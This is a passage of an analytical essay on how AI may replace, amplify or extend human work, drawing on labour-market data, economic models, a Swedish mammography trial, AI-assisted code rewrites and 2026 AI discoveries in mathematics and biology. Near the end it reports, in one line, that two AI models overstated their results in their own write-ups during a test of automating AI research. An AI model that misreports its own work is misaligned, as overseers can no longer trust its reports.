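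The sample showed no general loss of jobs. Total employment rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean AI has destroyed 19 percent of young workers' jobs in exposed occupations. In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

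The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those that AI barely affects. Base pay hardly diverged. This is roughly what one would expect if replacement had just begun, although employers were also hiring less across the whole economy.

The best evidence that AI itself is involved comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. These separate automated use, where people hand a task over to the model, from collaborative use, where they work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both. Where automated use was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Collaborative use showed no such pattern for this age group and was associated with slightly faster job growth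 for workers over 40. AI may therefore be replacing beginners while amplifying their older colleagues.

The paper presents these results as descriptive. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and controlling for education shrinks the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to know which estimate is better. If the pandemic damaged the skills of recent graduates, the smaller one is. But AI may be especially good at replacing what people learn from textbooks, and in that case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

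The trends also began to diverge before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. They have since lost 30 points relative to the least exposed, but about 13 of those points only reversed that boom. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank, adds that companies could not have replaced many people at the start of the decline, because OpenAI did not offer programmers access to ChatGPT's technology until March 2023 or sell a secure business version until August. This is a good objection for early 2023, but it explains less about why the gap kept widening until mid-2026.

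The mismatch with official surveys is more worrying. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample has too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops, so young people may have found exposed jobs at employers outside the sample.

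Exposure ratings can mislead too. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists, who look highly exposed because AI could help with 44 percent of their tasks. These tasks, mostly things like record-keeping, take up just 16 percent of their working time. When the researchers weighted tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from five other measures of exposure, so errors in a single list probably don't explain the gap.

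Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) describes a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations in France since late 2022, but no clear fall in total employment. Timing and exposure alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in those occupations in the same years. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Young Canadians were also having trouble in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for beginners in general.

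Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. Brynjolfsson was bolder in a Washington Post interview that August, which Slashdot quotes at length in *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* ("job apocalypse" is the Post's phrase). He expects AI to be enormously more capable by 2030 and unemployment to be "somewhere in its historical range", but he also warned that the labor market is "closing the on-ramp" for people at the start of their careers.

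Normal unemployment in 2030 would rule out the most frightening stories but not replacement, since claims handlers who take worse-paid jobs are not unemployed.

### The tasks that are left

The main objection is that most jobs and industries contain some tasks that are hard to automate, and that these tasks become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this idea.

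Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model every task is essential, so even if machines did an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would be no larger than the amount done of that one task. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do the calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

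When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single job. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly can ruin the rest. A worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others and does them better.

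A hypothetical radiologist spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, all at a quality of 1, and her output is the product of the four qualities. AI takes over reading scans and does it as well as she did, which leaves her 13.3 hours for each of the other three tasks. If quality rises in proportion to time, each reaches 1.33, and her output is 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.4 times what it was. Even an AI only half as good as she is at reading scans would raise her output by nearly a fifth. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure ratings overstate how many people AI will displace, because they add up tasks as if they were independent.

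The example makes favorable assumptions about the radiologist. A third more time with each patient probably won't make her a third better at talking to patients, and if it makes her hardly any better, most of the gain disappears. The gain also doesn't protect her colleagues' jobs. If each radiologist produces twice as much but the hospital's patients need only 50% more, the hospital needs a quarter fewer radiologists.

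In the O-ring model, people whose work consists of very few tasks also have no protection from replacement. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the model, compares management consultants with the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks. Consultants rank high on lists of jobs exposed to AI, but they do seven or eight different things, while nearly everything in a long-haul driver's job depends on driving. If a company spends $10 million to automate one task and 19 others remain, it still has to pay the worker. If that task is the only one left, the company saves the entire wage, so it has far more reason to invest.

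People who expect replacement reply that the bottlenecks won't last. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step projects on their own, are completing longer and longer projects. This matters because much human work consists of checking one step and passing it on to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performing runs of adjacent steps without a person in between. If an AI can write software but not test it, a person has to take over for the testing. Once the AI can do both, no one has to do the testing or manage the handover, so a modest improvement in quality can remove a lot of human work.

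According to MIT News, even Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effects are among the lowest, told the Washington Post that progress had accelerated around the start of 2026 and that agents were "certainly much better" at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects the weak links to stop limiting growth sooner. It predicts economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios.

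Longer projects by AI agents are good evidence about bottlenecks in software, where an agent can run a test to check its work. They are weaker evidence about bottlenecks in tasks such as comforting a patient, repairing a roof or taking legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

The two sides also have more in common than the argument suggests. Korinek and Suh also treat tasks as complements, with bottlenecks throughout, and wages still collapse in their model. When human labor stops being scarce depends on the amount of machinery per worker and the share of tasks automated, not on how badly the economy needs the remaining tasks. A bottleneck task pays well only while few people are available to do it. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers lose.

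Rising pay is therefore a poor sign that a job is safe. One reader of the essay on O-ring jobs observed that workers in these jobs would become more valuable with each task they handed over to AI, until they handed over the last one and the job could suddenly disappear.

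## Amplification: people do more and better work with AI

People who expect amplification think that most jobs will keep some tasks that need a person, and that AI will make the people who do them far more productive. When each worker produces more, each unit costs less to make, and competition pushes firms to lower their prices. Customers then buy more, and people who couldn't afford the product before start buying it. If sales grow enough, firms need at least as many workers as before. A job may therefore grow for decades even if it will disappear once AI can do its last task. If sales grow too little, customers still spend the money they save on other things, which other people have to make.

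### How much demand has to grow

Suppose a firm has ten translators who each translate 100 pages a week, and customers pay $20 a page, or $20,000 a week (these numbers are invented). AI then doubles each translator's output to 200 pages, and the price halves to $10. The firm still needs all ten translators only if customers now buy 2,000 pages a week. Customers would still spend $20,000, so each translator could still earn $2,000 a week.

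The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. Employment here stays the same if the elasticity is 1, because sales then double when the price halves. Dividing the 100 percent rise in sales by the 50 percent fall in price gives 2, which is too high because the percentages compound over such a large change.

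| Elasticity of demand | Pages sold per week | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14 |

The example is optimistic for the translators because it assumes their pay is the only cost. If pay makes up $12 of the $20 and the other $8 doesn't change, the price falls only to $14. Customers still have to buy twice as much, but the price cut is smaller, so the elasticity has to be about 1.9. The threshold rises further if the AI is expensive or the firm keeps some of the savings as profit. Elasticity can also change over time. People who have gone without translation may buy a lot when they can first afford it, and not much more after that.

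### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay also depends on how many people can do the work that remains. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two jobs that seemed doomed 40 years ago because they consisted largely of routine work that computers could do. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 percent, while their number has fallen by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent, while their number has grown by 175 percent.

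The two economists argue that computers took over different parts of the two jobs. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, leaving workers the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people qualify for that work, so those who do earn more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners did the tracking and pricing that used to require training, leaving workers the counting and stocking. Many more people can do that, so employers can fill more jobs at lower pay. In their account, automation changes the supply of qualified workers, which pushes pay and employment in opposite directions. This is in addition to the effect usually described, a fall in demand for workers that lowers both.

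Online shopping probably explains much of the growth in inventory clerks. But higher demand alone would have raised their pay, so the fall in pay suggests the job became easier to enter. Autor and Thompson also studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, and measured the expertise each task required by how specialized the words in its description were. Where an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent. This is a correlation, and it depends on specialized wording being a good sign of expertise.

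Total payroll, or pay multiplied by headcount, shrank by about 5 percent for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. A planner who looked only at total payroll would conclude that inventory clerks did better, but an individual clerk would still rather have been in accounting, provided she kept her job.

The same task can be expert work for one person and inexpert work for another. For senior software engineers, routine code and simple debugging are the easy part of the job. If AI does them, senior engineers can spend more time on design, and Autor and Thompson expect their pay to rise. For junior engineers, writing code that works is the expert part. Autor and Thompson predict lower pay for them but possibly more jobs, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skills. So far, American payroll records instead show less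 hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI and little change in base pay.

Diagnosis is one of a doctor's expert tasks. If AI becomes good at it, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners could earn more and take on work that rules now often bar them from doing. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist this.

The outlook for radiologists is also worse under this framework than under the O-ring model, in which a radiologist who lets AI read her scans becomes more valuable because she does the rest of her job better. If her skill at reading scans sets her apart, more people could do the remaining work, and her pay could fall even as her output rises.

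### Cash machines and bank tellers

American bank tellers are a favorite example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines meant each branch needed fewer tellers, but between 1980 and 2010 banks opened enough new branches to make up for it. Banks also hired more loan officers, personal bankers and fraud specialists, as Schickling notes, and branches came to focus more on customer relationships than on transactions.

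Teller numbers fell once customers could bank on their phones. A law passed in 2000 had made this easier by giving electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. Mobile banking automated the whole visit to the bank, not just one task within it as cash machines had. Tellers could still do things that a phone couldn't, but fewer people came in to ask for them.

The story shows that a machine can take over a central task of a job without employment in that job falling for 30 years, which is most of a career. It is weaker evidence that the machine kept tellers employed. Congress lifted most limits on branching across state lines in 1994, which gave banks another reason to expand. Total American employment also grew by about 40 percent between 1980 and 2010, so a stable number of tellers was a shrinking share of the workforce. Tellers are also famous partly because their case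 is surprising. Schickling himself mentions switchboard operators, whose narrower job almost disappeared.

We can't predict from the history how long AI will stay in what he considers its cash machine phase. But the history gives us reason to watch for products that make a whole service unnecessary, as well as for machines that do a worker's remaining tasks.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

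Some of the best recent evidence that AI can amplify skilled work comes from a randomized trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

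In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who did not have cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists with AI had 44 percent less reading to do. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support Mitchell Katz's plan to let AI clear most mammograms on its own.

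The main measure was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer of these cancers to 18 percent more. This met the trial's goal of ruling out a 20 percent increase.

The benefit to patients is harder to judge than the gain in detection. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 instead of 5.0), but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The others may be cancers that the next screening would have caught or that would never have caused harm. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were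 small and invasive.

The 44 percent reduction in reading time matters most for employment. A radiologist who needs only 56 percent of the time can cover 79 percent more women, so screening would have to grow by that much to keep total reading hours the same. Prices have little effect on this growth where public programs decide whom to invite. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that recent guidelines also recommend screening at ages 70 to 74 and from 40 or 45 to 49. Extending a program from ages 50 to 69 to ages 40 to 74 would add about 75 percent more women if every year of age had the same number, which is almost enough to keep reading hours the same. But a program can do this only once, and Sweden already screens women from 40 to 74. Breast radiologists are scarce there, so the time saved may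 go to other patients before anyone loses a job.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 British mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32 percent and detection rose by 17.7 percent. Such a system amplifies the first reader's work, but it also replaces the second reader.

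### Software rewrites

Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or some 700 working days in total.

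The translation introduced 19 known errors, which the team has fixed, and the new version fixes 128 older bugs. The developer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which relies on Bun, and found convincing evidence that it was already using the Rust version.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the estimate of a year is his own. The job also suited AI unusually well, because few software projects start with such a clear definition of success. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and about a million automatic checks showed whether it did.

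GitHub, a company that hosts and develops software, rewrote the program behind its Copilot coding agent in a similar way. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in AI costs, and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub advertised it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

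Neither Bun nor GitHub would have done its rewrite by hand, so AI did not take a year's work from three engineers at Bun. "We never would've done that", Sumner writes of a rewrite by hand, because it would have stopped all other improvements for a year. Toub (2026), the engineer who led GitHub's project, likewise says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

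Other companies are now rewriting their software too. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent projects at Shopify, X and Discord, and recalls that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Demand for rewrites therefore seems very elastic. This is weaker evidence about the rest of an engineer's work, because rewrites were so rare that few jobs depended on them. In *Engineering management after the cost of code collapsed*, Jedda (2026), a director of engineering, writes that the cost of plausible code has collapsed, but that it is "unproven" that AI has made whole engineering organizations dramatically faster. He calls carrying out the same plans with half the people "a bet".

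### One person's automation, another's amplification

Brynjolfsson worries that machines imitating people will make those people less valuable. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023) that a machine that copies a rare skill can amplify everyone who lacks it.

In the model, a job has two tasks, and the product needs both. Only a few people can do the hard task well, while anyone can do the easy one. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both. If AI takes over the hard task, everyone else can do the job too.

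Invented numbers can illustrate this. One skilled worker and two unskilled workers each have two hours. Without AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on the hard task and an hour on the easy one, produces $100 of output and earns at most $100. The other two earn $80 each elsewhere. With AI doing the hard task, all three can spend both hours on the easy one. Each could then produce $200, but splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes a fifth of that, and the AI costs $64. That leaves up to $96 in pay for each worker. At that pay, the skilled worker earns $4 less than before, the others earn $16 more, and the industry employs three people instead of one.

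The model assumes that customers will buy all the extra output at the old price, even though output has grown from $100 to $480. If the price fell by just 10 percent and the AI still cost $64, pay would drop to $80 and the unskilled workers would gain nothing. The authors also warn that the AI's owners might have enough market power to keep the gains. They present the argument as plausible and leave open how common such cases will be.

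Taxi driving is their clearest example. London's taxi drivers typically study the city's streets for three to four years, and digital maps now give the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but millions of other people could now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drive for Uber alone, but these counts don't measure drivers' hours or pay.

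AI had a similar effect in a call center for software support, where it suggested replies to agents during calls that averaged more than half an hour. The newest and least productive agents improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing, apparently because the others learned from the AI what the best already knew. Automatic translation is probably bad for translators, but it increased eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent.

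Augmentation can also hurt some workers. Computers and the internet did things no person could do, so they should have counted as augmentation, yet they mostly helped highly educated workers and reduced opportunities for people in the middle.

Whether a technology looks like replacement or amplification therefore depends on whose work a planner counts. Digital maps look like replacement if a list of exposed occupations includes taxi drivers but not Uber drivers, and more like amplification if it includes everyone who drives passengers for money. AI diagnosis would raise the same problem. The United States has about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and 3 million for registered nurses, so counting both groups together could hide large losses for the doctors.

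### When a few amplified workers replace the rest

Wherever sales grow less than productivity, amplifying some workers means replacing others, such as the four colleagues of the engineer who does a team's work. Evidence that AI helps individual workers can't refute this objection. The Swedish trial measured cancers and reading time, and the software rewrites were assessed on speed and cost, but none of these results show how many people the employer needed afterward.

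The risk to colleagues also depends on whom AI helps most. Employers have less reason to rely on a few top performers if AI mainly helps weaker workers, as in the call center, but they may decide they can do without beginners if it mainly helps experienced workers. How people use AI can change who benefits. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of creative work in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse because its text anchored their thinking.

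One team at OpenAI offers some evidence that a few engineers amplified by AI don't make other engineers unnecessary. Three engineers directed AI agents that produced about a million lines of code in five months, and the team averaged 3.5 completed changes per engineer per day. That average rose as the team grew to seven, which would give an employer a reason to hire more engineers. But the number of changes doesn't measure their value, and OpenAI sells the tool the team used.

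Amplification may also be temporary. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine briefly beat both people and machines playing alone, until the machines became so good that the human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may now be going the same way. Overall use of Claude shows no sign of this yet. According to Anthropic figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks in which AI works with a person rose from 47 percent in 2025 to 52 percent. But a share of tasks can mislead, because one project that someone hands over completely may contain more work than dozens of short exchanges.

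## New capabilities: AI does what no person could do

Bun's engineers could have rewritten their program by hand, but they would never have spent a year on it. Whether such a rewrite is amplification or a new capability depends on what we mean by work that people could not do before.

### Three meanings of "beyond human reach"

Some things are too slow or costly for people to do. A medieval king could have owned a million books if he had hired enough scribes, but no king hired that many. People have not yet achieved some other things, although nothing rules them out. No medieval king could buy an antibiotic at any price, because people didn't discover antibiotics until the twentieth century. A few things are impossible for people, even in principle, unless a machine does part of the work, such as seeing X-rays or correcting a motor's speed a thousand times a second.

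AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has mostly produced results that would have taken people too long. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken one expert almost six years.

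A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of something people had not yet achieved. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI model Claude. A rival claim appeared within hours, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alessandro Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI, after 12 years of effort according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). If the mathematicians now checking the draft find it correct, it will show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI.

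The length of Alpöge's proof doesn't in principle put it beyond what a person could do, either. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Someone who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would finish in about 12 years, roughly as long as Masullo spent on his draft.

The same goes for intellectual work in general, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out any calculation that a computer does. The tasks that people can't do even in principle mostly involve speed or the senses. Specialists caught some of the early pancreatic cancers that the REDMOD model spotted on CT scans, and doctors may be able to learn to see others, so this work isn't clearly beyond human ability.

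Some things are impossible even for AI. The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives the example of predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have limits like this and that people have nearly reached them. In most other tasks, he argues, people's knowledge and tools limit them, not their biology. A visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, and AI is one more tool that widens the gap between us and that visitor.

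The test for 2035 counts only products that nobody could have bought in 2025 as new capabilities. Work that was slow and expensive but is now cheap counts as amplification, and so does the new version of Bun.

### Why new goods matter more than cheaper old ones

History supports the view that new capabilities will produce most of AI's value. Brynjolfsson imagines a Greece of 3,500 years ago in which machines built by the mythical inventor Daedalus herd sheep, weave tunics, make clay pots, repair carts and bleed the sick. Output per hour of human work rises sharply, and everyone can live at leisure. But the Greeks are still much poorer and sicker than people today, because they have no vaccines, electric light or telephones, and extra clay pots are of limited value to people who already have enough.

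Suppose a household spends $2,000 a month on existing goods and would pay up to another $1,000 for as much more of them as it could use. If those goods became free, the household would gain $3,000 a month, and further improvements in producing them could not increase that gain. A cure for a disease that no doctor could treat before might be worth far more to the household.

New goods have also come with new jobs. Sixty percent of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, but this is weaker evidence for new capabilities than it looks, because an occupation can be new without making anything new. A social media manager, for example, does much of what an advertising clerk once did. The change was also slow. At an even pace over 80 years, new occupations would have taken over a little more than 1 percent of the remaining old jobs each year. After any ten years, only about 11 percent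 of workers would have been in occupations that hadn't existed at the start.

The story of the Greeks leaves out what they would have done with their free time. Some of them might have become inventors, so automating all the old work could have brought new goods sooner. The story also covers 3,500 years, and over a single decade, cheaper versions of existing goods may well matter more than new ones, since most of what people will buy in 2035 is probably on sale already.

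### What the discoveries of 2026 have been worth

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had almost no economic value so far. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) doesn't expect it to bring any magical new technology. His colleagues had believed the hypothesis for decades and had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results are now certain, but few people outside mathematics will act differently, because none of them were waiting for the proof. Yates compares the proof to understanding the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed.

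Any practical value is more likely to come from the methods in the proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics. Others can reuse that mathematics only once they understand it, and they don't yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

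De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so Alpöge's isn't one. This is largely a dispute about the word "proof". Independent mathematicians had run the code through several proof checkers by the next day, and the hypothesis is true whatever we call the argument for it. But the two philosophers have identified a real delay between getting an answer and being able to use it.

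In the fall, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of what computers can do. Many optimization problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for a range of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. People had not yet proved the conjecture, but they were making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof. The theorem may save programmers from looking for methods that don't exist, but it doesn't create a product that anyone can sell.

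OpenAI released the proof together with hundreds of other results, including some faster algorithms. One multiplies two whole numbers of *n* digits in about *n* × (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 steps instead of *n* × log *n*. For numbers with a trillion digits, this saves less than one step in a trillion. A new method for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in engineering and AI, is more promising. It takes about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*^2.373 before. For matrices with 10,000 rows, it would need about a third as many steps if both methods had the same overhead. Earlier record-breaking methods had too much overhead for practical use, and this one may too.

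In November AI also proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts didn't believe in, and that it doesn't change how people build quantum computers.

New capabilities have more obvious customers in biology. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a designed protein that binds to a chosen target could be a starting point for a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November that the company's general-purpose models can design such proteins using reasoning and computer code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino acid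 sequences and chose which candidates to test. The report says 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound to their target, with at least one success for each of the five targets.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a rate of 19 percent. The comparison is rough because some targets are harder than others. When GPT-6.2 redesigned parts of antibodies that already worked, about two-thirds of the new versions still bound their targets. In August, Anthropic's Claude had found binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

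Specialized software could already design proteins that bind, so these results are new only for general-purpose AI. NVIDIA's specialized model Proteina-Complexa is a better example of AI doing something people had not yet done. It designed the first from-scratch proteins that bind to carbohydrates. None of these designs is a medicine yet.

Another protein experiment had a more immediate payoff because laboratories already buy proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory, set up with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which an AI model chose the experiments. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Because it made an existing product cheaper, it counts as amplification under the 2035 test. Discoveries that qualify more clearly as new capabilities have earned much less so far.

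AI has also deciphered dozens of old coded letters. *'Mixed feelings'* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that an engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. Modern codebreakers had not solved these ciphers, but the general could presumably read his letter with the key, so the task was too slow for people without the key rather than impossible. Historians gain new documents from this work, but hardly anyone will pay for them.

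### From an idea to a product people use

A discovery adds to the economy's output only after someone has the idea and tests it, a regulator approves it if required, a company produces it, and customers adopt it. AI can make it much easier to come up with the idea without helping much with the later steps. Narayanan points out that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

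The following table shows how many years a new drug spends at each step. The numbers are invented, except for the ten years of testing, which is the low end of his range.

| Step | Without AI | Ideas ten times faster | Testing also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Production | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adoption | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 17.3 | 12.3 |

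Generating ideas ten times faster saves less than three years out of twenty, while doubling the speed of testing saves another five. On the original schedule, a drug that entered trials in 2027 would reach its first customers in about 2039, too late to count in 2035. Delays like this help explain why AI-driven innovation has only a small modeled effect by 2030, and why Vanguard's economists put new industries last in their sequence.

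*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. This is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and writing more than it speeds up experiments.

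A longer list of ideas is still useful if it lets scientists choose better ones. If a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and 1 in 10 works, it makes 10 discoveries a year. Tripling the list adds no discoveries if the new ideas are no better and the laboratory picks at random. If AI can pick ideas of which 1 in 5 works, the laboratory makes 20 discoveries a year with the same staff and equipment. The share of designed proteins that bind to their targets therefore matters more than the number of designs a model can produce.

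Mathematics avoids most of this problem because a computer can check a proof. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), an essay by a neuroscientist, explains that the proof checker Lean rejects false steps, so an AI can try a vast number of approaches and keep the ones that work. Experimental scientists never have perfect confidence in their data, and a missing proof is almost never what holds biology back. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", hard to solve and hard to check. Her team therefore chose a jellyfish protein whose green glow gives a quick, clear signal.

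Adoption can take the longest. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. Narayanan says it took 40 years to work out that electricity could bring power to any point in the building, which let owners arrange the whole factory around an assembly line. He expects AI to need a similar reorganization over decades, and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

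### Whether AI can invent better AI

AI could shorten this path if it learned to invent, including inventing better AI. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to devise an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and because they already knew of the human method, their runs did not test their ability to invent.

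In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) had reported a similar weakness. AI agents did all the engineering on two research questions with unpublished answers, but the people who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

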